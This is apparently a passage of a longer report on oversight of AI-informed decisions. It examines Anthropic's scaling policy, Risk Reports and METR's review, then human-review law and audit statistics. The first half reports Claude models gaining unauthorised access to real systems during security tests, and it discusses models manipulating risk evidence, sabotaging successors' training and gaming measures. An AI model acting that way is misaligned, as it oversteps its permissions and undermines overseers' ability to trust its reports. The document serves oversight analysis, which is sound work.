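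The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer also decides what the policy means where it is unclear, and proposes changes to it together with the chief executive. These two people also judge whether the evidence meets the standard, so they can propose changes to the standard they apply. The board has to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body.

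The board and the trust normally learn of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. But both must approve the report when a major reason for going ahead is the argument that Anthropic's model would add little to the danger that rival companies' models already pose. Anthropic could argue this even if the total danger was high, for example if rivals' models already gave a would-be attacker most of the help he needs.

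Anthropic's commitment to internal feedback has become less definite. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promised that "separate internal reviewers" would look for weaknesses. In a later version, it promises only to solicit internal feedback, which would allow the drafters' own teammates to do all the reviewing. Its practice may not have changed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) named its two internal reviewers, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave an internal Stress-Testing Team the unredacted report on Claude Mythos Preview.

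### When outsiders see the evidence

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule separate from its model releases, so it can release a model between reports. If that model is much more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed, the company publishes an analysis of the model's risks. For a model that only its staff use, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis after concluding that the risks are significantly greater than before.

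Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls that threshold a very high bar. Anthropic may be getting close to it, since METR found benchmark progress nearly twice as fast as before. However, that finding uses a different baseline, and the speedup was not entirely because of AI. Anthropic itself judges whether it has crossed the threshold, and so decides whether it must submit to review.

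Even a compulsory review may come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic can send the report to reviewers up to a week after it goes to the board and the trust, and the chief executive has normally approved it by then. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment, so they could finish more than five weeks after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to move to a process in which they finish before the board and the trust consider the report.

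Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that the trust did not request one for the August 2026 report.

That report also shows that the earliest decisions about a model can be made quickly and on little evidence. Anthropic held a formal review before giving staff Model 2, an internal model it considers somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. According to Mowshowitz, the review was much shorter than a full risk assessment and consisted mostly of discussions among key people. Most or all of the evidence in such a review comes from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic first tried Model 2 in a few places with better controls, which was sensible because nobody can know how a model behaves in real work before it has been used for real work.

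### How much of the evidence AI produces

Anthropic expects AI to do more of the work behind these judgements. Version 3.0 of its policy warns that models able to automate research might be "responsible for much of the research and analysis that underpins risk assessment". Anthropic says such models might also be good at deception, so analysts would have to consider carefully whether the models had manipulated the evidence.

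Claude Mythos already checks the exercises Anthropic uses to train its models for ones that reward seeking power. Mowshowitz thinks this is a good check but points out that it assumes each exercise works as its designers intended. If an exercise is impossible to complete honestly, a model may learn something from it that a reviewer who read only the instructions would not expect.

The August Risk Report also includes an official review by Claude. Anthropic had dismissed the worry that a company that knows what it will measure may end up with models that merely look good on that measure. Claude's review raised this worry, citing other parts of the report, and Mowshowitz thinks it is more serious than Anthropic allows.

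A reviewer that can read nearly 200 pages and notice a conflict between passages a hundred pages apart is useful, since an executive reading for an afternoon might miss it. But Claude was reviewing claims about Claude models, so it may share their blind spots. The review also has value only if somebody acts on it. Mowshowitz complains that in several places Anthropic concedes a version of his objection and then leaves its conclusion unchanged. Anthropic could treat Claude's objections the same way and still truthfully say that it had published them.

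The policy lists what each Risk Report must contain, including test results, safeguards and the reasoning behind the company's decision. It does not require Anthropic to disclose how much of the evidence or text AI produced. The company could therefore meet every requirement without telling readers whether a person or a model analysed the results that the chief executive relied on.

### The survey of sixteen staff

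Evidence from people can be weak too. In February 2026, Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the new policy. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most tests meant to measure this ability, so the conclusion rested mainly on the survey of 16 staff that METR criticised.

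METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies a flaw in the survey's most important question, which was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked "unlikely", and the result would have looked unanimously reassuring.

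Five of the 16 initially gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR says an accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and one did not answer.

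Contacting only those five was a mistake even if nobody pressured them, and METR, which saw summaries of the conversations, had no reason to think anybody did. Some people may have misread the question in a way that made the model look more capable, and others in a way that made it look less capable. Because Anthropic checked only the worrying answers, it could correct only the first kind of misreading.

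The survey's wording could also have influenced staff. They read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the risk in or out, and the key table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also objected to Anthropic's argument from the results, because AI could speed up research dangerously without completely replacing researchers, for instance if it ran all the experiments while people only set the direction.

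METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of it doing so. If METR had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

METR's reasons could not have justified Anthropic's original decision, because they rely on evidence that appeared after the model's release. At the time, the company had the survey and some internal data, which METR found helpful but not sufficient. The decision seems to have been right, but being right on weak evidence does not show that a lab's procedure works.

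METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the respondents and add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements, and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption. Those corrections would make the account of the survey accurate but would not improve the survey. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option such as "below 1%". It also wanted Anthropic to report measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently the company turns computing power into better models.

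By August, Anthropic was also using a test called CoBench, in which a model has to find the root cause of problems the company had already solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%. These scores are better evidence than a vote among 16 people, but Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, including any that Model 2 would have got wrong. The comparison therefore favours Model 2, and both models would probably have scored higher on the full set.

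METR's review also had limits. It began in March, and METR published its findings on 8 May, more than two months after the report came out. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it did not, and it removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details. Anthropic's policy already promises the same to reviewers in its formal process.

### From "very low" to "low"

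The chief executive and the officer must judge the risk from all this evidence, and Anthropic expresses the result in words such as "low". It rates the risk from misalignment this way, where misalignment means a model acting on aims that its developers did not intend. Bowman and colleagues called this risk very low, though not negligible, in October 2025. Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

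Mowshowitz points out that nobody has strictly defined risk ratings such as "low" and "very low". A reader cannot tell whether "low" means one chance in a hundred or one in ten thousand, and two executives could sign the same report with different numbers in mind. Summaries can also misstate the rating. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 because the summary at the front wrongly rated the risk "low", while the detailed section rated it "very low".

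The August change was a response to events rather than a new measurement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, after a configuration mistake had given them internet access. In its September system card, Anthropic attributed the higher rating to greater uncertainty after disclosures of this kind.

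According to Mowshowitz, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in these tests. Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to go back over its records. This weakens one of the arguments for a low rating, that staff would have noticed if models were behaving badly. The company said it was planning an independent review with METR.

Anthropic also said in August that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but that it had chosen "low" out of caution. This could mean that its leaders distrust their own reasoning, which would be healthy, or that the rating depends less on the report's long argument than on how worried the leaders feel.

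The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters had been off for eleven months, another problem disclosed in the same report. Mowshowitz was slightly reassured by the report as a whole, because he had expected mistakes at least this bad but had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. The disclosures are evidence of Anthropic's candour, but also of weaknesses in its controls.

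### The changed pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced this with two promises that depend on what its competitors do. First, if Anthropic has a model past the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses when Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are containing the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is in a close race with companies that aren't containing the risk.

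Anthropic argued that if one AI developer paused while others continued, the world could become less safe. The developers with the weakest precautions would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

A critic would say that Anthropic dropped a promise just as it was about to become hard to keep. Commitments are most useful when a company would rather not keep them. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about risk thresholds. If a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless, he expects the lab to change the threshold or otherwise ignore it. He accepts that a lab may sometimes have good reasons to relax a rule, but wants it to have much stronger reasons when a decision is already pending.

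A defender would say that Anthropic no longer expected to keep its old promise, and that admitting this was better than quietly breaking it. The new policy also added the Risk Reports, without which outsiders would know much less about Anthropic's mistakes. As GovAI notes, the reports give Anthropic a way to announce that the industry's risks are unacceptably high, even if it decides to carry on.

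The policy's wording doesn't establish what motivated the change, but the effect of the new promises is easier to see. Suppose two labs are equally advanced, and each would pause if it had a clear lead or could see that the other was being careful. If neither can verify the other's precautions, neither will pause, although both would prefer to. Anthropic recognises this problem and says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. In April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not commit it to pausing under any circumstances.

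Anthropic's plans for Model 2 are just as hard to interpret. Axios reports that the company does not intend to release the model but is not broadly slowing development. Withholding the model may be restraint. Mowshowitz suggests the model may be too dangerous to release, or that releasing it might help other companies go faster. But he also thinks it may be specialised for Anthropic's own work, in which case the company loses little by not releasing it.

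Sabotage by a model, the risk that worries Anthropic most in this area, remains even if the company keeps the model internal. Anthropic's policy says that, in the near term, sabotage is most likely to become possible inside AI companies that use models extensively, because those models could influence how the company trains and tests their successors. Keeping a model internal also removes public use as a source of evidence about its risk. METR trusted the "very low" rating for Opus 4.6 partly because the public had used the model for months without it automating any field of research, and nobody will have that evidence about Model 2.

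### Staff who can object

Anthropic's procedure relies on its staff at several points. They can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and can send the report to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer, including a board member if the complaint is about the officer. Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use contracts to stop them raising safety concerns in public. It also shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, partly so that they can object if the public version omits too much. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic had promised the unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary security clearance, but those staff now receive a version with minimal redactions.

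These protections work only if people know enough to object. An engineer who has run a safety test herself knows which results looked strange and which problems her team ran out of time to fix. She can refuse to sign a misleading summary, complain to the board, or resign and explain why. If AI agents run the test and write the summary, she may never find out about problems she would have objected to.

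Suppose, as an invented example, that ten people work on an evaluation and each has a 20% chance of noticing and reporting a serious flaw. If they act independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them reports it. If two of them do the same work with a group of agents, the chance falls to 36%, even though those two are just as honest and careful as before.

The company could use AI to make up some of the loss. If an AI reviewer independently caught 60% of such flaws, the chance that a person or the AI raised the alarm would rise from 36% to 74%. If managers dismissed half of the AI's warnings, the figure would be only 55%. An AI reviewer can read every log, and unlike many employees, it has no salary, shares or friendships at stake. A person who has spent a year on a model may want it to be safe enough to release. But managers who dislike an AI reviewer's conclusions can rewrite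 its instructions or switch to another model. They can fire an employee too, but she can then tell other people what she saw.

Outside evaluators are harder to replace quietly. Anthropic's rules for formal reviews exclude organisations with a financial interest in the company and individuals with close personal relationships there, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Outside evaluators can also find errors that internal review leaves in place. METR found a misstatement in the February report that remained after Anthropic's internal review. But METR learned about the one unanswered question because Anthropic told it, and it saw only summaries of the conversations with the five respondents. An evaluator who visits for a few weeks depends on insiders to know which records to request.

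Each of these checks is therefore more useful when the others are also in place. An employee can tell an evaluator where to look, and an AI reviewer can search a million lines of logs for the problem the employee suspects. So that employees can still spot such problems, a lab that hands its safety tests to AI agents could have a few people repeat part of each test by hand. It could also require the chief executive to answer every objection in writing before signing, including those from an AI reviewer, and send the unedited objections straight to the board.

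## How much human review key decisions need

Anthropic wrote the rules for its own reviews, while government offices have to follow rules made by legislators and courts. Many of these rules require a person to take part in decisions that AI informs, but almost none specify how long the person should spend on a case or how many mistakes she should catch.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide who is eligible for public benefits. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by rejecting a recommendation or stopping the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and authority. Article 14 specifies a number of reviewers only for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by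 their faces. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though other laws can waive this for policing and border control.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties. The CADE Project's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. The regulation also weakened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so organisations now only have to take measures to support staff learning.

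Article 14 also requires suppliers to enable reviewers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first time EU law explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. They doubt the clause will achieve much, because it binds only the supplier, while the bias also depends on the reviewer's motivation and on how her employer organises the work. It would also be hard to enforce, because to prove that a reviewer was biased, a court would need to know what she should have decided, which is often unknown. Awareness may not help much either, as Skitka's flight simulation suggested.

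Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it seriously affects them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The article may not apply if a person takes part in the decision, so an organisation has an incentive to add someone who just clicks "approve". EU data protection regulators tried to prevent this in 2017 with guidance that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

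The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a person's credit score, and a lender then decided to refuse that person a loan. The court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, the welfare officer's risk score might count as the decision if she nearly always followed it. But a court could not tell whether she followed the score from how often she agreed with it. The Dane County commissioners agreed with their software 70% of the time without seeing its recommendations.

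The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The act sets no minimum review time or share of errors caught, but ministers can define the term further through regulations. The act also allows organisations to automate more decisions if they tell the people affected and let them contest the result with a person.

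In the United States, the dispute is about the "principal basis" test for high-impact AI in White House memorandum M-25-21. The safeguards the memorandum requires include an impact assessment, staff training and a way to appeal. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security excluded several tools that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact, on the grounds that it did not fully rely on their outputs.

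One of these tools is a surveillance tower that scans the border and alerts agents when it detects what is probably a person. The department argues that the tower only reports what it detects. Froude, who works for the advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. She makes the same criticism of ELITE, an app that maps possible targets for deportation.

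Froude overstates her case when she suggests that nobody can judge an AI's output independently, since the hotline workers in Allegheny County corrected some badly wrong scores. But she is right about the tower, because an agent who drives out to an alert can see that a cow triggered it but can't check the places where the tower raised no alert. If a person triggered the alert, the encounter has already begun by the time the agent reviews it.

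Under Article 22 and the memorandum, an organisation may have fewer duties if a person is involved, so it has a reason to claim that its review is real. But neither rule requires it to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

### Green's objection and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveys 41 policies and argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Most people cannot provide the oversight required, because they follow bad advice and overrule good advice. The policies still make flawed software look safe, so an agency can adopt a system it would otherwise have had to defend on its merits. If the system harms somebody, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer.

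Aoki (2021) found that people initially trust an AI system more if they are told that a person is in the loop. Reviewers' working conditions may make this trust misplaced. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green as saying that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through.

Green wants an agency to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before the agency adopts it, and to submit its case for the system to public approval. Under this proposal, the welfare office would have to show that officers with thirty cases a day catch the score's mistakes, rather than just promise that an officer would check it.

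Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, accept much of the evidence but think that reviewers can succeed under the right conditions. Faas and colleagues took their four conditions from this paper: power, knowledge, self-control and motivation. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue that a reviewer who meets the first three is morally responsible for the outcome, and that she is effective if she also wants to prevent harm. An officer with no time to open the file lacks knowledge, so on this view she is not an effective reviewer, but it would be unfair to hold her responsible, which is a good answer to an agency that tries to blame her.

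Sterz and colleagues also warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does nothing. An office may create one by accident, for instance if officers can mark a recommendation as wrong but nobody reads the marks. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. The finding is about how people felt, not how many errors they caught, but it suggests that officers who can't change a decision will not feel responsible for it just because they sign it.

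Laux and Ruschemeier would strengthen the EU rules by having the technical standards refer to the latest research on automation bias. They also ask whether the law should regulate the risk of this bias directly rather than only require awareness of it. A system's tendency to produce automation bias does not currently affect whether the AI Act classes it as high-risk.

Sterz and colleagues explain what a reviewer needs, but these replies do not refute Green's point that agencies seldom have to show that their reviewers have it. An agency could address both points by testing its reviewers before relying on them and paying for enough of their time.

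### The hours that review takes

Suppose the welfare office makes 1,000 decisions a week and the software's recommendation is wrong in 20 of them (2%). An officer could spend five minutes per case reading the AI's summary, or 30 minutes checking the file independently. Reading the summaries would take about 83 hours a week, and the independent checks would take 500. If each officer has 30 hours a week for casework, the office would need three officers to read the summaries or 17 to do the independent checks.

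The table adds illustrative rates, which do not come from any study. In this example, officers who read only summaries catch 25% of errors and wrongly overturn 1% of correct recommendations. Officers who make independent checks catch 70% and wrongly overturn 0.5%. The last row assumes that 200 of the recommendations are to stop someone's payments, and that these contain eight of the 20 errors.

| Review | Hours a week | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions left |
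|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Summary of every case | 83 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Independent check of every case | 500 | 14 | 5 | 11 |
| Independent check of the 200 stopped payments | 100 | 6 | 1 | 15 |

Reading the summaries makes the decisions worse. The software is right 98% of the time, so for every wrong recommendation officers could correct, there are 49 correct ones they could mistakenly overturn. If they had overturned half as many correct recommendations, they would have spent 83 hours a week introducing about as many mistakes as they fixed. Checking only the stopped payments takes slightly longer and leaves ten fewer wrong decisions. It also focuses on the mistakes that could cause people to lose their homes. Under this plan nobody checks the other 800 decisions, so the office needs another way to find mistakes in them.

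Independently checking every case works best, but it saves little time because it takes about as long as deciding every case without AI. The software may still improve decisions, as a second opinion would. An agency that promises both careful review of every case and large savings of staff time should be able to explain which work its staff have stopped doing.

The cost of catching one error depends on the time per case, the error rate and the catch rate:

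hours per error caught = hours per case ÷ (error rate × catch rate)

For independent checks of every case, this is 0.5 ÷ (0.02 × 0.7), or about 36 hours. At £30 for an hour of an officer's time, the office pays about £1,070 for each error it catches. For the stopped payments, where 4% of recommendations are wrong, the cost falls to about £540. If the software improved until only 0.2% of all its recommendations were wrong, checking every case would cost about £10,700 per error caught. These figures leave out the harm from wrong overrides, but as a rough test, an office should pay for full checks where the harm from a mistake would exceed the cost of catching it.

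Another way to save time is to use software to select the cases that need a person. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which a model produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set contains only one answer, the software uses it, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people were more accurate when they could choose only from the set. The method suits a choice between fixed options better than a written summary. The probability is an average across cases, and it may not hold if new cases differ from the ones used to set up the method, so the software could be wrong more often than expected in cases that nobody reviews.

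### What random audits reveal

The office can learn a lot about the cases it doesn't otherwise review by independently checking a random sample of them. If a share *p* of decisions is wrong and an auditor checks *n*, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 1% error rate, that chance is 63% for 100 cases and 95% for 300.

A clean sample is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If an auditor checks 100 cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could easily be 2%. Roughly, *n* clean cases rule out error rates above 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 100 rule out rates above about 3% and 300 rule out rates above about 1%. Checking 300 cases takes 150 hours, which the office could spread over three weeks. Checking every case in those weeks would take ten times as many hours.

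The auditor may also fail to recognise some errors in the cases she checks. If she recognises 70% of them, her chance of finding at least one falls from 63% to about 50% when she checks 100 cases, and from 95% to 88% when she checks 300. If she reads only the AI's summaries, she may never find errors that don't show up in them, however many cases she checks.

Random samples are poor at finding errors concentrated in a small group. Suppose 5% of claimants have irregular earnings, and the software is wrong about a fifth of them but right about everyone else. The overall error rate is 1%, and a random sample of 100 claimants would include only about five from the group. An auditor who suspects the problem and picks 15 people with irregular earnings has a 96% chance of finding at least one error. An office should therefore review extra cases from groups it has reason to worry about, and also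 a random sample, which can reveal problems nobody suspected.

An audit finds a pattern of mistakes but misses most of the individual ones. If the software makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions and the auditor checks 100, she will probably see about two. The other 18 claimants benefit only if the office works out what went wrong and looks for everyone else affected. The Michigan agency did not do this when Grant Bauserman's case showed that its findings were unsound.

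### Decisions made only once

Audits work for a welfare office because it makes thousands of similar decisions. A government signs a particular treaty once, and a lab decides once whether to release a new model to the public, so there is no batch of similar decisions to sample. If such a decision is irreversible, finding an error afterwards does not protect the people it has already harmed.

The result of a single decision is weak evidence of whether the review was good. Suppose a model release leads to disaster 5% of the time after a careful review and 20% of the time after a careless one, and an outsider thinks a lab is equally likely to have done either. If the release goes well, the outsider's estimate that the review was careful should rise only from 50% to 54%. A careless lab could release several models safely and reasonably believe that its procedure worked.

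One alternative to sampling is to have each person involved in the decision record a judgement before seeing the AI's advice. Each would read some of the original evidence, estimate the chance of serious harm, give reasons and state what would change their mind. Experiments in which people decided first give only qualified support for this, but written records can also expose disagreement. If five executives separately estimate the risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, they can discuss why they differ, whereas a report they all sign calling the risk "low" would hide the disagreement.

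A second team can also analyse the evidence without seeing the first team's conclusions. At an AI lab, the team would need the original test logs and permission to run its own tests. If there are too many logs to read, the team should read a random sample instead of relying on an AI to select the important ones. Ideally it would use a different model from the first team, or none, so that the two teams are less likely to miss the same things.

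This is a lot of work for one decision, but far less than routine review requires. Four people working 35 hours a week for three weeks would spend 420 hours, less than the 500 hours the welfare office would need to check one week's cases. Labour is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for a large AI lab. It is probably harder to find qualified people who did not help build the system and to give them full access before the deadline.

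The organisation can also assign someone to argue against the decision. This makes objecting easier, because colleagues can't treat it as disloyal when it is her job, but they may dismiss her objections as something she was told to say. She is more useful if she can see the original evidence and ask for further tests, since otherwise she can only criticise the wording of the report. Her role should not replace objections from people who really disagree, because a manager might then point to her as proof that the organisation had already heard the other side.

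Delaying a decision gives these reviewers time to finish. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and an extra month of review would have a 50% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. The delay would have a 1 in 100 chance of preventing the harm, so it is worthwhile if the harm would be more than 100 times as bad as the delay. A lab with competitors may consider a month's delay very bad, while the public would bear much of the harm from a flaw, so the lab and the public may disagree about whether to wait. Waiting is useful only if someone uses the time to look for the flaw or new evidence is likely to arrive.

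A delay may also let the organisation split one large decision into smaller stages, each of which can provide evidence for the next. A government can try a benefit rule in one town for three months, and a lab can give a model to a few hundred users before releasing it to everyone. Splitting the decision does not help if the first stage is irreversible. For instance, once a lab publishes a model's learned parameters, people can copy them and the lab cannot take them back.

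An organisation can learn from decisions it will never repeat if the people involved make checkable predictions that are scored later, such as whether outside testers will bypass a particular safeguard within six months. A standard measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

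Five releases with 20 predictions each would give a lab 100 results, enough to compare executives with their AI advisers. The comparison works only if each executive recorded her predictions before seeing the AI's. It also covers only questions with observable answers, which excludes what would have happened if the lab had withheld a model it released.

### What limits a reviewer's capacity

The figure of 17 officers is based on the assumption that an officer can check the last file of the week as carefully as the first. But vigilance fades, as Bainbridge described, and errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images, similar to luggage scans, for tools. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did.

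Reading a benefit claim is different from searching an image, so these percentages would not apply to the welfare office. But its officers would also see few errors. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, an officer who independently checks 16 cases a day would find a wrong one about once every three days. If the error rate fell to 0.2%, she would find one about every six weeks, and could easily conclude that she was wasting her time.

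Oversight can also be dull. Sterz and colleagues give the example of somebody overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles whose mind wanders because she has so little to do. Faas and colleagues note that experts who move from doing a job to supervising an AI may find the new role monotonous and remote from their expertise. Participants in their workshops wanted to contribute to the work itself and discuss it with colleagues. An office may lose its best caseworkers if it gives them nothing to do except approve summaries.

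Reviewers may lose skill while still doing the job. The best-known evidence is the 2025 colonoscopy study that Gan and Gan cite. It covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, and compared those from the three months before the centres introduced AI with those from the three months after. Detection fell by six points (95% interval about 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were highly experienced, so even long practice may not prevent skill loss. The study does not show that patients were worse off overall, because it left out colonoscopies performed with AI.

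More output also means less time to review each piece. He et al. (2026) studied 802 software developers whose output doubled, which would halve the review time for each piece of work if reviewers' hours stayed the same. An organisation can avoid this by hiring more reviewers, reviewing fewer things or producing less. If it does none of these, it will review less carefully, perhaps without anyone having decided to.

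The welfare office could use the same hours to protect its officers' skills and audit the software. Each week, officers could decide 100 randomly chosen cases from the original files before seeing the summary or score, which would take 50 hours. This would give them practice on ordinary cases, which they would miss if they saw only the difficult ones. The office could then compare their decisions with the software's and investigate the disagreements. The random reviews and independent checks of all the stopped payments would together take up to 150 hours a week, or five officers instead of 17.

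Agreement in those 100 cases would not prove that both were right, because an officer and the software can make the same mistake. The office would still need someone more experienced to investigate a few of the cases where they agreed.

### Measuring whether review is real

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, because the software can record it automatically. A very short time is strong evidence that nobody checked, since an officer who approves a decision after 20 seconds cannot have read a sixty-page file. A long time is much weaker evidence that the review was effective. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, freelancers spent about 20 minutes on each question without improving on GPT-4's answers.

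Average times can also mislead. An average of ten minutes could mean that officers spent ten minutes on every case, or 46 minutes on a fifth of cases and one minute on the rest. The office should count the cases that took less time than an officer needs to read the file. It could also record whether officers opened the original documents, though officers who know this may open documents without reading them.

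The override rate is even harder to interpret. In the labour example, officers who read only the summaries overturned 15 recommendations in every 1,000. Only five of those were wrong, so this review added a net five wrong decisions. Officers who made independent checks overturned 19, of which 14 were wrong, so their review removed a net nine wrong decisions. Yet the two override rates, 1.5% and 1.9%, are almost the same. Similarly, the better and weaker bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study overrode the algorithm about equally often.

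An override rate of zero over thousands of cases is a warning sign, because no software is likely to be right every time. But a minimum rate would encourage officers to overturn correct recommendations to meet it. To interpret a falling rate, the office has to examine a sample of the recommendations officers accepted as well as those they overturned.

The office can measure the catch rate directly by inserting cases with known mistakes into the officers' normal work and counting how many they notice. It must remove these cases before a missed mistake can affect a real claimant. Planting errors may also keep officers alert by making errors less rare. If 2% of recommendations are already wrong and the office plants enough errors to raise this to 5%, an officer who checks 16 cases a day will see an error most days.

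The result depends on which mistakes the office plants. Beck and colleagues found that reviewers catch typing errors far more readily than errors of understanding. The office should also plant omissions, for example by giving an officer a summary that leaves out a hospital letter in the file. Officers may learn to recognise planted cases that look artificial. Real mistakes from old cases, with the names and dates changed, would be harder to recognise as planted.

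Small tests are imprecise too. If an officer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. That range is too wide to judge one officer, but combining the results of 17 officers would give the office a useful estimate. The test also has to include correct recommendations and count how many the officers overturn, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

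The office can also estimate its catch rate without planting errors, by having two people independently check the same cases. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The first person caught six of the second person's 10, which suggests that she catches about 60% of errors. If her 12 are 60% of the total, there are about 20 errors, and both people missed about four of them.

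This works only if the two people's chances of finding an error are unrelated. If both read the same AI summaries, they may produce these same lists and both miss another 20 errors that can't be seen in the summaries. The calculation would still give a total of 20 when the true number was 40. At least one of the two should therefore work from the original files, and the office should still plant some omissions to see whether she finds them.

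Regulators could ask for these results when an agency claims that human review makes its AI less risky. For example, Homeland Security could run a training exercise in which its agents review invented ELITE leads, some of them pointing to the wrong person or address. It could then publish the share of false leads and the share of correct leads that agents rejected.
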